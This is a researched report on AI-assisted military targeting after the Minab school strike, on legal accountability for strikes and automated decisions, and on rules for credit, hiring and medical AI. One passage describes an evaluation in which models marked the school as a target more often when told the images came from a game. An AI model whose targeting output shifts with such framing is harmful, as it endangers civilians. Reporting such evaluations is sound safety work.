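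By early July, nobody had ordered the third and fullest damage review, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike, but the US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review.

Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report on the strike would come out after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In mid-November the Pentagon was still declining to comment because of an ongoing investigation. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

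### Would a slower process have caught the error?

A slower process without AI would have helped at some steps but not at others.

| Step | Who could have caught the error | Would more time have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The note of 2019 | The analyst, or a supervisor who passed it on | No, they had almost seven years |
| The database entry | Staff who maintain target records | Only if someone had rechecked the site |
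| Entry into Maven | Anyone who saw the warning about old data | Probably, if they had acted on it |
| The recommendation | An imagery specialist with old and new pictures | Probably, if comparing them was part of the review |
| Civilian-harm review | The civilian-protection team | Only with enough staff and a request to review the site |
| Approval | A commander who asked when someone had last checked the site | Only if the answer led to a new check |

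Albergotti reports that people normally review planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of satellite images. But reviewers who see only the current image and an old description may find nothing odd. Another week would not help much if they spent it reviewing the same material.

The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. It had chosen this target without modern AI and without having to approve 1,000 others that day. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases planners used to check for protected sites did not have the embassy's new address.

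Searching the web and comparing old and new images of each target need not have taken long. If each target took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one working day for about 31 people. This check might still have missed some schools, but the one in Minab had a website and a visible playground. The Pentagon could have made time for the check while still using Maven for the rest of the planning.

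A slower campaign would also have attacked fewer places on the first day. That might not have saved this school, because the Guard's navy was a priority target. But if 1% of target records are wrong, a force that attacks 1,000 targets will hit ten wrong sites, compared with one if it attacks 100. There is no public count of how many other targets in Iran had outdated records.

### More AI to check the intelligence

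Central Command has since changed its procedures, partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing a September Bloomberg report, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for updating a target's file before an attack. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

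Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases. Staff who see a flag can stop one attack, but the original record could mislead the next planner unless someone also fixes it.

Whether the new software check makes attacks safer depends on how many outdated records it catches and how much checking people still do themselves. Suppose ten records are outdated and reviewers catch five. If the software catches eight, only two remain even if the reviewers stop checking. But if it catches only three and the reviewers stop checking, seven remain, two more than when reviewers worked without it. Central Command does not seem to have published how many outdated records the software misses.

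In March, Albergotti said AI would be unlikely to make the Minab mistake. A test published in November by Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, gives some reason to doubt this. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Vals showed models public satellite images from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall was visible, and asked them to mark military targets. A trial counted against a model if the model drew a box that covered the school or placed a point within the building's outline.

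Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, while OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. When Vals told the models the images came from a game, Claude marked the school 23 times and three OpenAI models marked it 9, 11 and 13 times. The models' answers about the same building could change with how the task was described. Anthropic said the uses in the test broke its rules and that it was already developing more safeguards.

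The test does not show what happened in February. Anthropic unveiled Opus 5.5 in September, according to Reuters, so that model played no part in the attack. Maven contained an earlier version of Claude, but no public evidence shows that Claude classified the school. Vals used commercial models rather than the versions that companies tailor for government, and it tested them without Maven, military databases or human reviewers.

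The Vals test is also limited evidence of how well Central Command's new checks would work. Vals asked the models to find targets, whereas a checker looks for reasons to reject a target and can use more than satellite images. A fairer test would give the software a mix of correct and outdated target files, along with everything an analyst could look up, and count how many of the outdated files it caught.

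## Who is answerable in law for an attack that a system recommended?

The people who plan and approve an attack are legally responsible for it, and so is their state, even if software recommended the target. But a commander who approves a wrong recommendation in good faith has probably not committed a war crime, even if many civilians die. Her state may still have broken the law if its forces skipped a check they could have made, though victims have few ways to hold it to account. The company that supplied the software usually faces the least legal risk.

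### What commanders must do before an attack

The rule of distinction allows a force to attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Forces must also take precautions, which are detailed in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States and Israel haven't ratified the protocol, but the core of these duties binds them as customary law.

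Anna Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), points out that Article 57 is one of the few rules in the law of armed conflict that plainly assume a human decision-maker. A force can't satisfy it by arguing that the software verified the target.

Much depends on the word "feasible". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the usual definition, whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A platoon under fire can therefore do less checking than a headquarters with a week to plan. Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. By this argument, a headquarters that could spread 1,000 strikes on fixed buildings over ten days, but carries them all out on the first day with five minutes to check each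 target, can't use the shortage of time as a defence. The argument is persuasive for a warehouse that will still be there next week, but weaker if the enemy would use the ten days to move its missiles, because the definition also allows for military considerations.

### What a reasonable commander does with a recommendation

Lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of the "reasonable military commander". Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, explains this as what a trained and competent commander would decide in good faith, in similar conditions and with only the information known at the time. But the commander also has a duty to verify, which requires her to look for information she could feasibly get, so ignorance won't always excuse her.

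The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, illustrates how hard this could be with a hypothetical case. At 2.47 a.m. an ally's model recommends a strike to a commander, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has never met the analysts who built the file and has 90 seconds to decide, while the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The Cove proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask. The first is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. Others concern where the data came from and whether Australia's own rules allow the strike, whatever standard the ally uses.

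Commanders have always acted on reports, such as tips from foreign intelligence services, without seeing all the grounds for them. Relying on a tip is reasonable if the source has been right about similar things before, and if someone can question the source or confirm the tip another way. The same tests apply to software. A confidence score of 0.94 means little unless someone has checked how often recommendations with that score prove correct in similar conditions. A second source doesn't help if it draws on the same data as the first, as the reviewers' sources apparently did in Minab.

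A commander could reasonably accept a well-tested system's output that a truck is standing at a crossroads. If the system classifies the driver as a fighter, she needs to know the basis for that classification. She has to judge for herself whether the expected deaths would be excessive, although software can help her estimate how many people are nearby. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is widely accepted that people may use automated tools to inform such judgements, but only to a limited extent, and the exact limits remain in dispute.

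Human Rights Watch takes the stricter view that users who can't see when a system's inferences are unreliable can't comply with the law. Taken literally, this would also rule out many human sources. But an officer can ask an informant how he knows something, so the objection is strongest against software that gives only a score. It is weaker if the officer can open the images and reports behind the score and has time to read them.

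The standard of reasonable conduct could also weaken. It depends partly on what trained commanders normally do, so if most of them approve recommendations within a minute, doing the same may start to look reasonable. A court could avoid this by asking which checks were feasible rather than which were usual.

### How software could improve precautions

Supporters argue that these systems can help commanders meet their duties. Blanchard and Bruun cite some commentators who expect better estimates of civilian harm, for example from software that maps critical infrastructure. Dorsey, who is mostly critical, accepts that such tools can sometimes help prevent violations. Greipl sees much of their potential in decisions made well above the tactical level.

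New tools can also raise the legal standard, since feasibility depends on what is practically possible. A staff with 1,000 targets might once have been unable to compare old and new satellite images of every site. If it has software that does this in seconds, it can hardly call the check infeasible. A force that has such a tool but doesn't use it could then be in breach.

Whether civilians benefit depends on how the force uses the time it saves. Suppose a staff has 100 working hours and needs an hour to verify each target. If software cuts that to ten minutes, the staff could verify 600 targets, which might leave the error rate unchanged and produce six times as many mistakes. It could instead keep to 100 targets and spend another 50 minutes on each, which could make attacks much safer.

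### Who answers if the recommendation was wrong?

Suppose a system labels a warehouse as a weapons store. A commander believes the label and approves an attack, but the warehouse holds food, and the attack kills 30 workers. The table gives the likely result under each route to accountability.

| Route | What it requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| War crime by the commander | Intent and knowledge | Not guilty, if she honestly believed the label |
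| Command responsibility of her superior | A subordinate's crime that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Not guilty, if she committed no crime |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state's forces | Responsible, if they skipped a feasible check |
| Liability of the supplier | Depends mainly on national law and the contract | Rarely liable to the victims |

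The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An honest mistake about the target is a defence if it means the attacker lacked this intent, even if a more careful person would have avoided the mistake. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as enough for some unlawful attacks, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required more. Carelessness alone isn't enough in either court, which may be why the UN mission on Minab stressed that the failure to verify that target went beyond negligence.

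The United States applied similar reasoning after one of its aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them knew the building was a hospital. American military law can also punish negligent failure to perform a duty, so the commander in the warehouse case could still face charges for an offense other than a war crime.

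A known error rate makes intent harder to assess. Suppose an officer approves attacks on 1,000 people from a list that she knows is wrong about one person in ten. She can believe that each person is probably a fighter, yet be almost certain that about 100 are not. A prosecutor examining a single attack will find that she believed the target was probably lawful, but across the whole campaign will find that she was almost certain civilians would die. Additional Protocol I requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't express doubt as a percentage. The person who decided to use the list may be more culpable than the officer, since he accepted the error rate for every case at once. The law is unsettled on whether accepting it would amount to intentionally attacking civilians.

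The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than what soldiers often mean by the term, which is that a commander answers for whatever her unit does. Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, which The Cove proposes as a basis for training, require superiors to prevent and punish breaches by people under their command. Under the Rome Statute, a military superior can be guilty if he should have known about his subordinates' crimes, which is easier to prove than intent. Software can't commit a crime, so a commander isn't liable for its errors as if it were a soldier under her command. The doctrine could apply to a general who has reason to know that his officers are approving targets they believe to be civilian.

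State responsibility doesn't generally depend on finding a guilty individual. A state answers for the acts of its armed forces, even when they disobey orders, and owes compensation for breaches. Its responsibility in the warehouse case therefore depends on what all its forces could feasibly have checked. If another office had photographs of food deliveries, the commander may have done everything she could even though the state had not. Lawyers disagree about whether the state breaks the rule of distinction if everyone involved made a reasonable mistake.

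Even a strong claim may never lead to a judgment. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Only states can bring cases to the court, and it can decide them only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. National courts often refuse to hear claims about combat.

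Suppliers are even harder to hold legally responsible. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, and it can generally convict an executive of helping with a crime only if the executive did so on purpose. American courts often protect contractors that built equipment to the government's specifications. Human Rights Watch points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say companies should look for abuses linked to their products and take extra care in conflicts. These principles aren't legally binding, so a victim can't sue a supplier based on them alone.

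### Why rules on autonomous weapons miss decision support

The UN talks on autonomous weapons generally do not cover a system if a person must approve each attack, even if that person approves every one.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. This clearly applies to autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether states must review decision-support software, especially when it is one part of a larger system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that states must review such software if it is built into a weapon or influences how forces use weapons. On that view, most targeting software would need a review.

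A system may need more than one review because its use can change. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that a review of Maven as a video-analysis tool might not cover its later use for targeting. Software can also change while its purpose stays the same. The Cove suggests that Australia decide when updating, retraining or replacing a model should require a new review. Under such a rule, the Pentagon might need a new review when it replaces Claude in Maven.

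The main American policy on autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is similarly limited to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It can cover a missile launcher that points out targets to its operator, but arguably not a targeting map at headquarters, although the map could influence far more attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right.

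Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, think regulators have neglected these systems because they seem benign. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that a person who makes the final decision will also correct the system's errors, though this is easy to assume.

### What current policies require

A table in The Cove sets out the American, British and NATO wording side by side. It also includes the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023.

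| Text | What it requires of people | Does it cover decision support? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Only as a function of a weapon system | Internal policy |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" | Yes, as part of military AI in general | Internal policy |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Yes, as part of military AI in general | Political commitment |
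| Political Declaration (2023) | Training for those who use or approve AI, including on automation bias | Yes, by name | Political commitment |

"Appropriate" leaves commanders a lot of freedom. It can reasonably mean ten seconds for an incoming missile and two days for a building in a city, but a force could also use it to defend almost any procedure. The Declaration deals most directly with training the people who approve recommendations, but training alone didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice. According to The Cove, Australian commanders who deploy with allies in practice follow whatever standard is built into the ally's software.

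The American directive on autonomy in weapons requires people who authorise or operate the weapons it covers to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). It doesn't ban any particular weapon, an official told Breaking Defense when it came out. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year afterwards, according to CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

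The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter about a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The doctrine says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm and, as Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* relays, warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says clear ethical guidelines are needed but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That could be true of current practice without ruling out the future the doctrine describes.

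The UN holds separate talks on autonomous weapons and on military AI. In September 2025, 42 states taking part in the weapons talks called for "meaningful human control", a stricter phrase than any in the table. Australia was not among them. The General Assembly also arranged exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which were broad enough to include decision support. These were informal, so they could set an agenda but not bind anyone. Human Rights Watch asked states to use them to clarify how existing law applies and where new law is needed.

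### What Anthropic's limit leaves open

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its language models be used for fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the Pentagon. According to The Cove, a presidential order ended the company's federal contract on 27 February. A federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request for an emergency stay on 8 April.

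The war on Iran began the day after the order, and US forces reportedly used the version of Maven that contained Claude to choose targets. A limit on fully autonomous weapons doesn't forbid this as long as a person approves each attack. If software proposed 300 targets and an officer approved each one after ten seconds, the limit would allow it, but it would forbid the same system without the officer, even if the force attacked the same 300 places.

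Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that such a limit treats a person's approval as the main safeguard, even though approval doesn't guarantee legal judgement. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection from attack only while taking part. The approver therefore has to know what the civilian is doing now, which a score based on months of phone data may not show. Villar accepts software that displays information for people to assess, but thinks ready-made target profiles prevent them from understanding the context. This seems too strong, because an approver with enough time and access to the evidence can still investigate a proposed target. It is hard to dispute her narrower point that a click doesn't prove anyone made a judgement.

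Anthropic's limit still has some value. An officer who approves 300 targets can reject one that looks wrong, and a supplier can define "no human approval" in a contract more easily than "enough human thought". But a company can enforce its limits only while the customer needs its product, and the Pentagon has already recruited other suppliers.

### Does decision support need its own rules?

Many states think existing law is enough, including the United States, which has long taken this position in the talks on autonomous weapons. Their best argument is that the legal duties fall on people, whatever tools they use, so adopting new software doesn't remove those duties. Assaad and Dorsey, who want much stricter controls, agree that commanders remain responsible regardless of the technology. A treaty that defined today's systems in detail could also be out of date within a few years. But existing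 law gives little guidance on how much checking a recommendation needs, and armed forces rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge whether their checks were adequate.

Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that people can trace how a system works and that its users can handle its speed and scale. It would prevent a repeat of the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza. Depending on what "basis" means, it could also suspend the use of software that finds a clinic next to the target. States could exempt tools that only remove targets from a list, though staff might then check the remaining targets less carefully.

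Another option is to regulate systems by their effect on the decision, whatever their label. Blanchard and Bruun give this some support. Besides citing the Patriot's two modes, they warn that decision support becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if its users passively approve its output. They suggest looking at where a force uses the system, who can authorise an attack and what the software connects to. For example, some experimental systems can cue a weapon automatically for the user.

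Their comparison also shows why the labels are still useful. Limits on an autonomous weapon's area and running time make sense because the person who activates it has to foresee what it will do later. When a person approves a recommendation, access to the evidence matters more, because they have to be able to challenge it. A rule based on effect would still need different requirements for these two situations.

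Blanchard and Bruun think states could reasonably add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, give it a separate process or leave it to general talks on military AI. States have more than a decade of experience with the autonomous weapons talks, but the mandate of those talks is narrow. A separate process could cover more but would cost more, and it could produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons. General talks are flexible but may produce nothing specific enough to help a commander. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a separate process.

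A force can also easily change a system's effect after a legal review. It could test the software with reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each target, then allow them 20 seconds once a war starts. The software and its label would stay the same, so a rule based on effect would work only if changing the time allowed per target triggered a new legal review and the force recorded how long its reviewers took.

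## Who is answerable in law when an organisation acts on a score?

An organisation that refuses a loan, turns down a job applicant or dismisses an employee is generally answerable for that decision, even if it only followed a score. The company that supplied the score may also be answerable. But many rules that protect the person affected apply only if the system played a large enough part in the decision, so courts and legislators repeatedly have to settle when a recommendation counts as the decision itself.

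### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, put her side of the case and contest the result.

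A woman in Germany, whom the courts call OQ, tested this rule after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA, the credit agency that had scored her, gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores. It cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it had used or how much each counted, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

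In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the judges held that a credit agency can itself be making an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. They were concerned that if only the lender made a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not explain it because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duty to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR now falls on the agency, not just on the lender.

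Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling depends on a finding of fact. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low, and the Court of Justice did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough. Suppose 200 applicants score below a bank's threshold. If the bank refuses 196 of them, the score clearly determined the outcome. If the bank reads their files and lends to 80, the score probably didn't. An agency could therefore sell the same score to two banks and be making automated decisions about only one bank's customers, perhaps without knowing which bank's.

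A refusal rate is weak evidence of how a bank decides, because a loan officer who reviews every file carefully and agrees with every score has the same rate as one who follows the scores without opening a file.

### What counts as human involvement

In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data-protection regulators warned companies that they can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

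Britain inherited Article 22 but has replaced it with rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. An organisation may make most decisions automatically as long as it tells people about them and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

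The Act doesn't define exactly what makes human involvement meaningful, though ministers can add detail by regulation. It requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, according to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules*. Presumably, the more a decision rests on a profile, the more the person involved must contribute. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, says review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

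The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. It proposes a broad meaning for "decision", according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*. That meaning could lead British courts to treat some credit scores as decisions too. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind those courts, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

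Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* sets out two options for employers. They can accept that a process is automated and apply the safeguards, or redesign it so that a person is meaningfully involved. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours. If the employer admits that the process is automated and 3% of the applicants contest the result, the reviews would take five hours. The new law therefore gives employers less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed each case, but the other 970 applicants in this example never get a review. In *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

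### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by what organisations use them for. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, recruiting and managing workers, and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

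Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A deployer such as a bank has these duties whether or not a person approves each decision.

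Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format. But a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. A supplier therefore can't claim that a system that profiles and ranks job applicants is exempt as "preparatory" just because a manager makes the final choice.

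Software that summarises applications is a harder case. A summary that leaves out an applicant's most recent job could ruin her chances even though the software gives her no score. The supplier is the first to assess whether its own product is exempt and must document its assessment, but it has a commercial interest in the answer.

The main high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

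### Can a supplier be liable for a hiring recommendation?

The leading American case is against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use the software and received only rejections. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in 2023, mainly for disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it.

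Workday argued that it only supplies software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because federal discrimination law can cover an agent to whom an employer delegates its usual functions. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, which is part of hiring. Lin distinguished this from a tool that only applies an employer's own criteria. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and did not accept that Workday was an employment agency.

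In June 2026 the judge let most of the expanded case continue, including claims under California law by applicants who live elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that those claims could proceed at this stage because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening tools from California. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

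No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, the company said that its tools look only at qualifications and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". A rejection at 1.30 a.m. suggests automation, but it doesn't show whether the software judged the applicant or applied a minimum requirement that the employer had set. Evidence that it applied the employer's requirement would make Workday's defence much stronger.

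Employers have good reason to follow the case, but they can't use it to escape their own liability. American discrimination law applies to an employer's selection methods whether the employer wrote the test or bought it, even if a manager approved every result. An applicant might still prefer to sue the supplier, because proving that one tool is biased could be easier than bringing a separate case against each employer that rejected her.

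### California and Colorado

California employment regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that existing discrimination law covers automated tools, whether or not a person approves the decision. The state's privacy agency has issued separate rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. These rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

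In September 2026 California also passed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily", a term the Act doesn't define, must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the employee in writing that it used the system.

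Corroboration can also be a weaker check than it sounds. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* says a manager must back up the decision with other evidence, but the Act also lets the manager use the data behind the system's output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner recorded few parcels. A manager who checks the scanner log will find the same low number and corroborate the recommendation, even if the scanner was broken. He would be much more likely to discover the fault by talking to her.

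California's SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, although a bill the governor vetoed in 2025 did, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The state can seek a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while its replacement mainly requires notices and gives consumers certain rights (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

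The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and other important matters. To meet this test, a system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests this threshold may be lower than the old law's, and notes that the new law drops an exemption for banks.

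After a refusal, the organisation has 30 days to describe the system's role. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not "default to the system output". However, the organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender with thousands of small loans might argue that fully reviewing each refusal costs too much.

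If a system's influence leads to unlawful discrimination, Colorado courts must divide the fault between the supplier and the organisation that used it. The law voids contract terms that shift the cost of one company's own violations to the other, unless the customer used the system in a way the supplier hadn't intended. People can't sue under the new law for a missing notice or review, because only the attorney general can enforce those duties. For the first fiscal year, which covers six months of the law's operation, the state budgeted $46,190 and two fifths of a full-time post to implement it.

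### What a nominal approver changes

The rules differ in how large a part the system must play and in whether a person's involvement can take an organisation outside them.

| Rule | System's part in the decision | Can a person's involvement take the organisation outside it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing, or the user draws strongly on a score | Yes, if the person really decides |
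| UK GDPR since 2026 | No meaningful human involvement | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act | A listed use in which the system profiles people or otherwise poses a significant risk | No |
| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, if the person analyses the output and can change the decision |
| California SB 947 | Sole reliance is banned, and primary reliance requires corroboration | Partly, since corroboration makes primary reliance lawful |
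| Colorado, from 2027 | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | No |

Suppose a retailer's software rejects 500 job applicants a day, and an employee spends about 17 minutes confirming the rejections, at two seconds each, without opening the files. She probably doesn't meet any of the tests in the table for real involvement. But the retailer decides for itself which rules apply, and the applicants receive a letter from the hiring team. They have no reason to suspect that nobody read their applications, so they don't ask for an explanation or a review. Unless a regulator examines the logs, the employee's confirmations are enough in practice to keep the retailer outside the rules.

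Colorado's approach avoids this problem, because the retailer would owe the same notices with or without the employee. It also places those duties on a firm whose recruiters use a score but still read every application carefully. That burden seems reasonable, since such a firm should find it easy to explain its decisions.

Rules that depend on how much a tool influences a decision can create a different loophole. Colorado's law doesn't cover a tool that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A firm might replace its scores with summaries that describe some applicants as "strong" and others as "limited", then claim that it no longer ranks anyone. The attorney general could reasonably treat those words as a classification, but would need to see the summaries first.

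### A doctor who follows or rejects advice

Negligence law generally compares a doctor's conduct with what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Following software's advice isn't a defence in itself, and rejecting it isn't automatically negligent. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, point out that doctors therefore take a legal risk when they follow advice to depart from standard care. If a doctor follows a recommendation to give twice the usual dose and the patient is harmed, the doctor has to justify the dose. Doctors might therefore use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and patients wouldn't benefit when the unusual advice was right.

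Juries may be more lenient than this suggests. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection.

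Rejecting advice also leaves evidence. If software marks a shadow on a scan and the radiologist dismisses the mark, the patient's lawyer can show it to the jury. This gives doctors a reason to follow up even doubtful warnings, which could protect them in court but expose patients to unnecessary tests. A short note explaining why she dismissed the mark would help the radiologist, provided she had a clinical reason.

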